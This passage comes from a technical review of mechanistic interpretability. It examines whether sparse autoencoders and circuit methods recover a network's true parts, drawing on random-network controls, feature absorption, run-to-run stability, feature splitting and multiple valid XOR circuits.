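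Other results suggest that how a network is trained affects its internal structure. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that AI agents breeding pictures without a fixed target evolved a picture of a skull that changed smoothly when the researchers perturbed its network. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but trained a small autoencoder alongside the main network and penalised activations that the autoencoder could not compress. With the penalty, a network that drew a butterfly developed much more regular neurons. Two of Kumar's co-authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, took part in this work.

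A picture network is trained on every pixel, so it never receives a new input. The skulls are therefore evidence about editing and further learning, but not direct evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Sheppard and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs with a transformer that learned division modulo 97. Such networks often fit their training examples quickly but start to solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. The best version of the penalty cut the median number of training steps before this happened from 98,000 to 8,000.

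That fits the idea that regular internal steps help a network generalise. But in some versions, an autoencoder that learned nothing also cut the time to between 33,000 and 41,000 steps, so some of the benefit may come just from compressing activations into fewer dimensions.

### Shorter descriptions that people can trace back

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test than matching outputs. People should be able to reconstruct what each part of a decomposition does from its explanation, to within a chosen error. Among the decompositions that pass, they prefer the one with the shortest description. That length includes both the description of the parts and their connections and the description of how those parts relate to human concepts, but only the first is easy to calculate.

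Their example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives four scores, two for kinds of animal and two for colours. Each weight costs 8 bits to describe, and each part or connection costs 16 bits. They compare three descriptions:

- **One block.** A single matrix connects all 64 inputs to the four scores, which takes 256 weights.
- **Entangled.** The first 32 inputs pass through four intermediate numbers, which feed both the animal scores and the colour scores. The other 32 inputs go only to the colour scores. This takes 208 weights.
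- **Separated.** The connection from the intermediate numbers to the colour scores is gone, which leaves 200 weights.

| Description | Parts and connections | Weights | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 × 16 = 48 bits | 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Entangled | 10 × 16 = 160 bits | 208 × 8 = 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| Separated | 9 × 16 = 144 bits | 200 × 8 = 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

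The separated version is the shortest and the easiest to understand, because someone studying colours can ignore the animal inputs. It is a valid description only because deleting the connection didn't change the scores. If the network had used animal inputs to judge colours, the scores would have changed.

The ranking depends partly on how many bits each part or connection takes. At 80 bits each, the single block would take 2,288 bits and the separated version 2,320, so the least informative description would rank first. Gauderis and colleagues say the exact values matter less than the direction of the change, but a sufficiently different value reverses that direction. They argue that a good coding scheme should give shorter codes to structures that people find easier to understand. Finding such a scheme for a large model is hard, and they don't test their account on a trained language model.

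Existing methods differ in how closely they stay tied to the original model. Looser ties let researchers find more natural parts, but make it harder to locate those parts in the model.

| Method | What has to match the original model | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Studying individual attention heads | Everything, since the parts are the model's own | Mechanisms that cross the boundaries between parts |
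| Single-layer transcoders | The output of each layer | Mechanisms that span several layers |
| Attribution graphs | Only the overall output | Which of the model's parts carries out each step |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing, since researchers train a new model | How any existing model works |

The requirement to reconstruct every part would rule out the one-step version of the Boolean network, which does not account for the second-layer neuron. Olah's memorised latent is harder to rule out because it reproduces the layer's output on p. It would pass a test that used only the training data but fail one that included small changes to p. Gauderis and colleagues let researchers choose which inputs count, so the strictness of their definition depends on that choice.

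### What toy networks can show about large ones

Researchers can use toy networks to prove that a failure is possible, help explain why it happens, and test a remedy against a known answer, which is rarely possible in a language model. Toy networks can't show how common the failure is in large models, where the trade-offs between solutions may be quite different.

The one-step version of the Boolean network is a table of all the correct input combinations. It needs four latents for two pairs of inputs, and doubles in size with every new pair. The network's own method needs only two neurons for each pair and one to combine the results. For 20 pairs, the network would need 41 neurons and the table more than a million latents. In a large model, it would probably be impractical for a transcoder to replace such a calculation for every possible input.

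But it wouldn't have to cover every input, only those common enough in its training data to matter. Shortcuts therefore seem most likely on frequent passages such as licences, and less likely where a model has to combine familiar pieces in new ways. This is only a guess based on two very small networks.

The step from the skull to language models is more speculative. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three attempts. They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms for the same sum, although a single mechanism that some words disrupt could make the same mistake. GPT-4 answered both correctly. It might have learned one general way to add, or enough separate ones to cover both cases, and we can't tell which from its answers.

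Sheppard and colleagues cite more direct evidence that large models are at least partly well organised. The models' activations for things such as days of the week and colours form simple, regular shapes. These shapes don't show how the model uses the activations. Researchers can test whether a later layer depends on an earlier one by blocking the information that passes between them and checking whether the answer changes. Doing this in the Boolean network breaks the calculation, so the one-step account is false even though it matches every output in the truth table.

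## Does sparsity show that the parts are real?

Researchers could test the one-step account of the Boolean network because they had set its weights themselves. With a trained language model, they usually have to rely on indirect signs that a decomposition has found the network's parts. Two common signs are that few parts are in use at a time and that people can describe what each one responds to.

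Accurate sparse reconstruction and recognisable latents are some evidence that the parts are real, because most data has no sparse description. An autoencoder couldn't accurately reconstruct 768 random numbers from 32 latents, so if it can do this with a network's activations, they must have some structure. If many latents also match familiar ideas, such as Arabic script, it would be quite a coincidence for the network to organise its activations in some other way.

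Critics mostly accept that there is structure but doubt that it reveals much about the network. Text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is missing from most sentences, and a network might pass this sparsity along without having learned anything. The sparsity could also come from the method, since an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents to adjust may find a sparse, readable description that has little to do with the network's own parts.

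### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input.

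| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Partly randomised | Trained | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Fully randomised | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Before training | The model's starting values | The model's starting values |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token appears | Trained |

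Each autoencoder used 32 active latents to rebuild the residual stream at one layer. A language model then described 100 of each autoencoder's latents from texts that activated them. To test a description, the language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in passages were ones that activate the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the three random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores for the random versions were also mostly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The gap in interpretability was clearer in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

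The noise control suggests why the random networks did so well. It kept the trained weights but gave tokens no consistent embeddings, and its latents were almost impossible to describe. A random network has learned nothing, but it processes the same token in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that token. In one untrained network, a latent responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, running shoes or medical equipment.

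Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that random networks preserve sparsity already present in their input. If an embedding x is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then a random weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z has not, so the new activation has an equally sparse description. The other explanation is that random networks create or increase sparsity. In small experiments, the outputs of random two-layer networks had fairly sparse descriptions even when the inputs were random numbers. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more in transformers.

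The trained and random networks differed in a way that the average scores did not show. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks most still responded to only one or a few. Some latents in the trained networks responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well, which is better evidence of learning than a high average score.

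The experiment shows that a sparse set of describable latents can come from the text alone. It doesn't show that the latents of trained models are artefacts. A random network can't predict text, so its latents couldn't pass the removal test that Bricken and colleagues applied to their Arabic latent.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the other possible source, the method. They first made artificial activations of 100 numbers each from a set of 3,200 known features, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

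When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So autoencoders with the same sparsity and error can find very different numbers of real features.

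Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn much less. For Gemma 2 2B, each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time.

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder:** the readings that activate each latent are random. Only the thresholds and the decoder are learned.
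- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. (This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The table shows three of their measures. Probing is how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept, such as a text's language, where guessing would score 0.50. Editing tests whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it gives for Paris.

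| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90 on a test of how well descriptions predict when latents are active. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests is not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

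Their summary that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline does well on all of them. In 30 comparisons per measure across two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The soft-frozen latents also had plenty of room to learn, so their good scores don't show that learning is unnecessary. Each latent had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. A latent that starts along a direction r, at right angles to a real feature f, can still move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to the feature to about 0.31. The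 editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

The probing scores are probably the most informative. Among more than 70,000 random directions, one is likely to align with almost any concept by chance. So finding a latent that identifies French text, for example, is weak evidence unless the latent identifies it clearly better than the best of an equal number of random directions.

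### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field has this problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places at once without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, for example, testing 10,000 places where nothing is happening gives about 500 false positives.

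A statistical correction fixes that mistake, but interpretability also has a harder version of it, where an effect is far too large to be due to chance yet no larger than in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a simple probe could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a random language model. The words in a review carry its sentiment, and some of that information survives random processing.

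The proposed remedy is to test every explanation against an explicit alternative. Researchers can build these alternatives easily because they control the whole network. They can randomise the weights of the whole network or of a single block, shuffle the labels, rotate the activations, or use a partly trained version of the model. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the real network would rank first out of 21 by chance only 4.8% of the time.

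The right comparison depends on the claim. A random rotation is a good test of the claim that a layer's neurons are its natural parts. In the cat and car example, rotating the axes makes the description less sparse when cats and cars are rare, so the original axes are special. The same rotation would reveal little about a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder could learn a rotated dictionary and be just as sparse. A claim that training produced the latents should be tested against a random network.

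An explanation can beat a random alternative without being the only one that does. Suppose cats and cars each appear independently in exactly two thirds of the pictures. The real features, a and b, then average 1.33 active parts, and so do the mixtures, u and v. Almost any other rotation averages 1.78. Both descriptions would easily beat a random rotation, but we couldn't use sparsity to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about circuits: many incompatible ones can be both small and faithful. It recommends reporting all the explanations that meet the requirements instead of picking one.

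### When a sparser description is worse

Sparsity can also favour a description that is wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation on "short" is s + t. An autoencoder could reconstruct this sum exactly with two latents, one for each direction, each with an activation of 1.

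A single latent along (s + t)/√2, with an activation of 1.41, could also rebuild s + t exactly while the "starts with S" latent stays off. This uses one active latent instead of two and a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2, so it lowers either kind of sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption, because the narrow latent absorbs the general feature. They reproduced it with four artificial features, all of which the autoencoder recovered when they occurred independently. They then made one feature, present in 5% of the inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present. This absorbed version is sparser, with an average of 0.25 active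 latents per input, compared with 0.30 for a correct description of the two features.

The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed off for "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about the same amount. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the word's first letter. When the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

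*SAEBench* describes a latent that might be active for 95% of the words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. A reader who looks only at the texts that activate it most strongly would not notice the gap. This matters little for spelling, but a latent for deception with similar gaps would be unreliable for detecting it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, which is evidence against the hope that larger dictionaries will solve most of the remaining problems. Their measure probably underestimates how common absorption is, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely off and one other latent clearly takes over.

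The dictionary still contains the information, because the latent for "short" writes the direction for S. In principle, someone could find every latent that contains part of that direction and add up their contributions. But they would then have to read many latents to follow one feature, which a sparse description was meant to avoid.

### Structure that may not be sparse

Some of what a network represents may be relevant almost all the time. For example, a language model needs to represent its position in a sentence in order to predict a full stop, and every token has a position. Sparse autoencoders learn some latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, but researchers have often suspected that these dense latents are training faults.

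In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took Gemma 2 2B's activations, removed all the directions that an autoencoder's dense latents used, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the activations.

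Many of these latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph, others that influence how certain the model is about the next token, and others that favour next tokens starting with a particular letter.

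Another group of latents seems to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered the model with this pair, a language model could nearly always tell which side a continuation was on if it had examples from the same text to compare. When the examples came from other texts, it could not tell in 71% of cases. These latents might mark whichever topic is current, or they might have a very abstract meaning that nobody has worked out.

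Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even so, a penalty that removes dense latents could make a dictionary look better while describing the network less well.

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a 2026 conference paper, give the dense part its own channel. The rebuilt activation becomes

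x̂ = B(Ax) + sparse part

where A compresses the activation x into a few numbers and B expands them again. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a channel of only 24 numbers, about 1% of the size of the residual stream, reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The remaining latents also did better at identifying concepts at the same sparsity.

Removing what the channel captured multiplied the model's loss by 7.5. The 24 directions along which activations vary most nearly coincide with the channel's, so they make a sensible comparison. Removing them multiplied the loss by 2.8. The dense part also held information about meaning. Removing it cut accuracy at classifying the topics of exam questions from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related sparse latents made almost no difference.

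These results are good evidence that sparse dictionaries handle an important part of the activations badly, at least in this layer. But the channel doesn't explain that part. For any rotation R of the 24 numbers, B(Ax) equals (BR⁻¹)(RAx), so the output is the same for any choice of axes. This is the same problem as with a and b versus u and v, but here there is no sparsity that might settle the choice.

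A small exploratory study tested whether causal effects could replace sparsity. It ran Gemma 2 2B on two similar prompts and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed between the prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for a particular answer. Changing the top 100 neurons moved that preference by about 11 points, while changing 100 random neurons moved it by 0.05. The top neurons also had more sharply peaked activations, which made the neurons easier to interpret.

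The comparison with random neurons is too easy a test. As a commenter pointed out, people could find a small set with a large effect even if the neurons were arbitrary, especially if they ranked the neurons by gradient. The sharper peaks may also come partly from choosing neurons whose activations had changed a lot. Applying the same ranking to randomly rotated axes would be a better test. Measuring causal effects can narrow the search for the neurons behind one answer, but this study doesn't show that it can identify a network's parts.

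### What makes a sparsity score informative

Researchers often choose L0, so a low value alone is not evidence that the parts are real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an autoencoder with random weights and a threshold tuned so that about 25 latents are active, as in the trained autoencoder it came from. Low L0 is more informative when the reconstruction error is also low, because the activations must then have some structure that the dictionary can use. But that structure could come from either the text or training.

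The most useful control is to train the same autoencoder, with the same L0, on a randomised copy of the network. If reconstruction and the readability of the latents are about as good for the copy as for the trained network, those scores are not evidence of learned structure. If they are clearly better for the trained network, especially among latents that respond to many different tokens, that would be evidence of learned structure. It would not rule out absorption or mixed features, because a trained network's activations can have several sparse descriptions.

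To find out whether the parts are right, researchers need a case where they already know the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses artificial data and adds a perfect autoencoder built from those features. A good benchmark should rank the perfect autoencoder first, the trained ones next and a random one last.

Even when the true parts are known, a score needs to be compared with what random directions would get. Korznikov and colleagues measured the average similarity to the true directions in their sparse transformer and found 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder and 0.71 for a transcoder. Each true direction had 256 numbers and was scored by its similarity to the closest of 8,192 learned directions. With that many to choose from, random directions would score about 0.23. The autoencoder was therefore about 30% of the way from chance to a perfect match, and the transcoder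 about 60%.

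## Does the same decomposition come back when the method is rerun?

Comparing a dictionary with random directions tests only whether it has found some structure. To test whether it has found one particular structure, we can train it again. If a network has definite parts and a method identifies them, a second run should return the same parts, perhaps in a different order, even if the dictionary is larger.

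When the parts differ between runs, training may have stopped short of the best decomposition, or several decompositions may be equally good by the method's criteria. Better training could help only with the first problem.

### Two runs with different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

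Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match them between runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the directions the latents read and once on the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this test, the two runs shared only 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

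Latents found in both runs were easier to describe on average, but many found in only one run also made sense. One of these unshared latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest available match in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words.

Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for every autoencoder in its first Gemma Scope release. The dictionaries therefore all started from the same weights, which may partly explain why other researchers could match latents between neighbouring layers in that collection.

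### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in a run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained one that wrote in a similar direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Latents reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the dictionaries were smaller and latents only had to write in similar directions to count as a match.

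The unstable latents mattered less individually than the stable ones. The researchers removed four times as many unstable latents, because these are active less often, and still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also referred more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable latents from one run still spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, so they were not random. In the cat and car example, this would be like two runs finding the same plane containing a and b but turning the axes by different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding can therefore cause instability,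 though it may not be the only cause in language models.

A latent that reappears when the method is rerun is also better evidence of learned structure than one that is merely easy to describe. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still had accurate descriptions.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the same latents will reappear when the method is rerun. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of the latents matched. After 50 million, 29% matched. More data may not remove the problem entirely, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents levelled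 off at about 8% as training approached 10 billion tokens.

### The price of stability

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should prioritize consistency between runs, and report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable settings. Consistency depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for four types at similar levels of sparsity. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

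| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more accurate types are less stable. The ReLU version has hardly any unstable latents, but it leaves 16.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Types that are equally accurate can also differ in stability. With more active latents, JumpReLU and TopK each explained 90.2% of the variation, but 60% of the JumpReLU latents were stable, compared with 50% of the TopK latents.

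Limiting where the directions can point can make a decomposition more stable across reruns. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. It also reports that older dictionary learning methods are more stable than sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the data less well. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) instead gives the latents an order, so they are not interchangeable during training.

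Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of the loss of accuracy by pooling latents from several runs. They used the latents that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder, then trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary autoencoder, but the method requires training several autoencoders to get one. Longer training made some of the latents drift towards less common directions, which suggests that unstable directions do help with reconstruction.

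*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) traces part of the instability to the encoder, which estimates all the latents' strengths in one pass. In a test with known features, one autoencoder had learned the features' directions almost perfectly, but its estimated strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for the best strengths separately on each input raised the correlation to 0.98. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a dictionary can be fairly stable even when the strengths assigned to its latents are not. It calls an autoencoder identifiable only if independent runs on unlimited data would agree on both the dictionary and the strengths, apart from order and sign.

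Choi and colleagues therefore dropped the encoder and solved for the strengths on every input during training. Across four image and language models, directions matched between runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. The averages for six other methods were about 0.71 and 0.57, though the best of them came within 2% on direction similarity. The new method's reconstructions were about as good as those of the other methods.

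Training takes more computation, and the models were small. Choi and colleagues also use a stronger algorithm of the kind Bricken and colleagues deliberately avoided, so it may find the same features every time even if the network can't use them.

### How a stable method can be wrong

A method can also return the same result on every run because it makes the same mistake each time. If cats and cars are so common that the mixtures u and v are sparser than a and b, a method that finds the sparsest description will always return u and v. Feature absorption could recur in the same way.

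Duplicate latents can also inflate a stability score. Choi and colleagues tested a version of their method without the penalty that keeps latents distinct. On an image model, its directions matched between runs with an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates of others, and its score fell when the researchers removed them.

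Choi and colleagues found that stability correlated strongly with recovery of the true features on artificial data, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. This supports using stability as a test, though they say it doesn't prove recovery. The artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, as the methods assume, and real activations may depart from that in ways that cause similar errors in every run.

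### Larger dictionaries split their latents

A method that gives the same decomposition on every run may still give a different one when the dictionary is larger. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, they found three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, an effect called feature splitting.

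Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why sparsity favours latents that combine several features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a latent for each combination and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser and equally accurate, but a reader has to learn nine latents instead of six, and none of them represents blue on its own.

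"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" calls a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its parts splits into smaller ones. The paper tests completeness by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes for GPT-2 small. Some latents from the larger autoencoder made the smaller one's reconstruction worse, because it already represented the same information. Others improved the reconstruction, because they represented information the smaller autoencoder had missed altogether. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close equivalent in the next smaller autoencoder, with 768 latents.

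To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German topics and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model identified the original latent from five options 73% of the time.

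The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the larger latents were not simply sums of its parts. Those parts presumably also depend on the second autoencoder's size, so they are probably not the basic units. This supports the main conclusion that no dictionary size is uniquely correct. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

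Methods built for stability also have this problem. Choi and colleagues found a latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary. It corresponded to six latents in a dictionary four times as large, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shape. These distinctions may be real, but the parts the method finds still depend on the dictionary's size.

### Why the weight components did not multiply

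Braun and colleagues ran a similar test on VPD, their method for splitting weights. They repeated the decomposition of their small language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents, and counted how many were active at least once per million tokens. The count, sparsity and reconstruction all stayed about the same. By contrast, the number of active transcoder latents grew when the dictionaries went from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries.

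An invented example shows why removing parts in any combination discourages splitting. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and its inputs always point in one of three directions, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A transcoder can use three latents, each of which reads and writes one direction. On the input d₁, the first latent reads 1 and the others read −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. The one latent still active then produces exactly the right output.

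Weight components have no ReLU of their own. If VPD used three matching pieces and marked only the first as important on d₁, its removal test could still leave the other two on. Leaving the second on changes the output from (1, 0) to (1.25, −0.43), and leaving both on changes it to (1.5, 0). The three pieces also sum to 1.5 times the layer's real weights. Two pieces at right angles avoid both problems, so extra capacity goes unused.

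Even the smallest run had room for 19,456 subcomponents, about twice as many as the original decomposition used, so Braun and colleagues would expect the count to stay flat, as it did, if the model has a fixed number of parts. They report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, though all were small.

But two runs can produce the same number of parts without producing the same parts. The two pieces in the example could lie along any pair of perpendicular axes. If both pieces matter on every input, the test gives no reason to choose one pair over another, so two runs could produce two parts each and have none in common. To rule this out, researchers would need to match subcomponents between runs, as Paulo and Belrose did with latents.

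### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

All these methods search for a good decomposition without listing the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list the alternatives. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

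They first listed the network's circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each circuit, they then looked for every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR. XOR can be written, for example, as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". For each of their formulas, the researchers searched for neurons that could be carrying out its intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing those neurons' activations with values from another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

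Some of this variety comes from the kind of explanation the researchers allowed. Suppose a neuron adds the two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "true", but an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. Describing it as counting the inputs that are 1 would cover both readings. But the kind of explanation allowed can't account for the 85 circuits, because the researchers found those before interpreting any neurons.

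As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they have to do many things with the same neurons. But the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates.

A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

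### Traps and ties

The XOR results concern circuits, but dictionaries have the same problem. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the most favourable case, in which activations really are sparse sums of fixed feature directions. They show that even then, training can get stuck or reach a perfect score with the wrong features.

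Their example of getting stuck has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which could represent cat and car, and two latents, at most one of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first latent responds with strength 1 to either feature and writes (0.5, 0.5), while the second never responds. Every picture of a cat or a car is then reconstructed as half cat and half car. The total squared error is 1, but it would be 0 if each feature had its own latent.

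Small adjustments don't help, because (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two features, is the best output when the latent's response is fixed, and 1 is the best strength when that output is fixed. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among latents that gives some latent more than one feature. Paulo and Belrose likewise attribute the differences between runs to the many places where training can settle.

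The usual remedy is to restart latents that never respond, so that the second latent can take over one of the features. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, restarting them lowered the final error. Tang and colleagues also propose tying some latents to directions that researchers must already know. On artificial data, a TopK autoencoder then recovered 87.6% of the remaining features, up from 84.9%.

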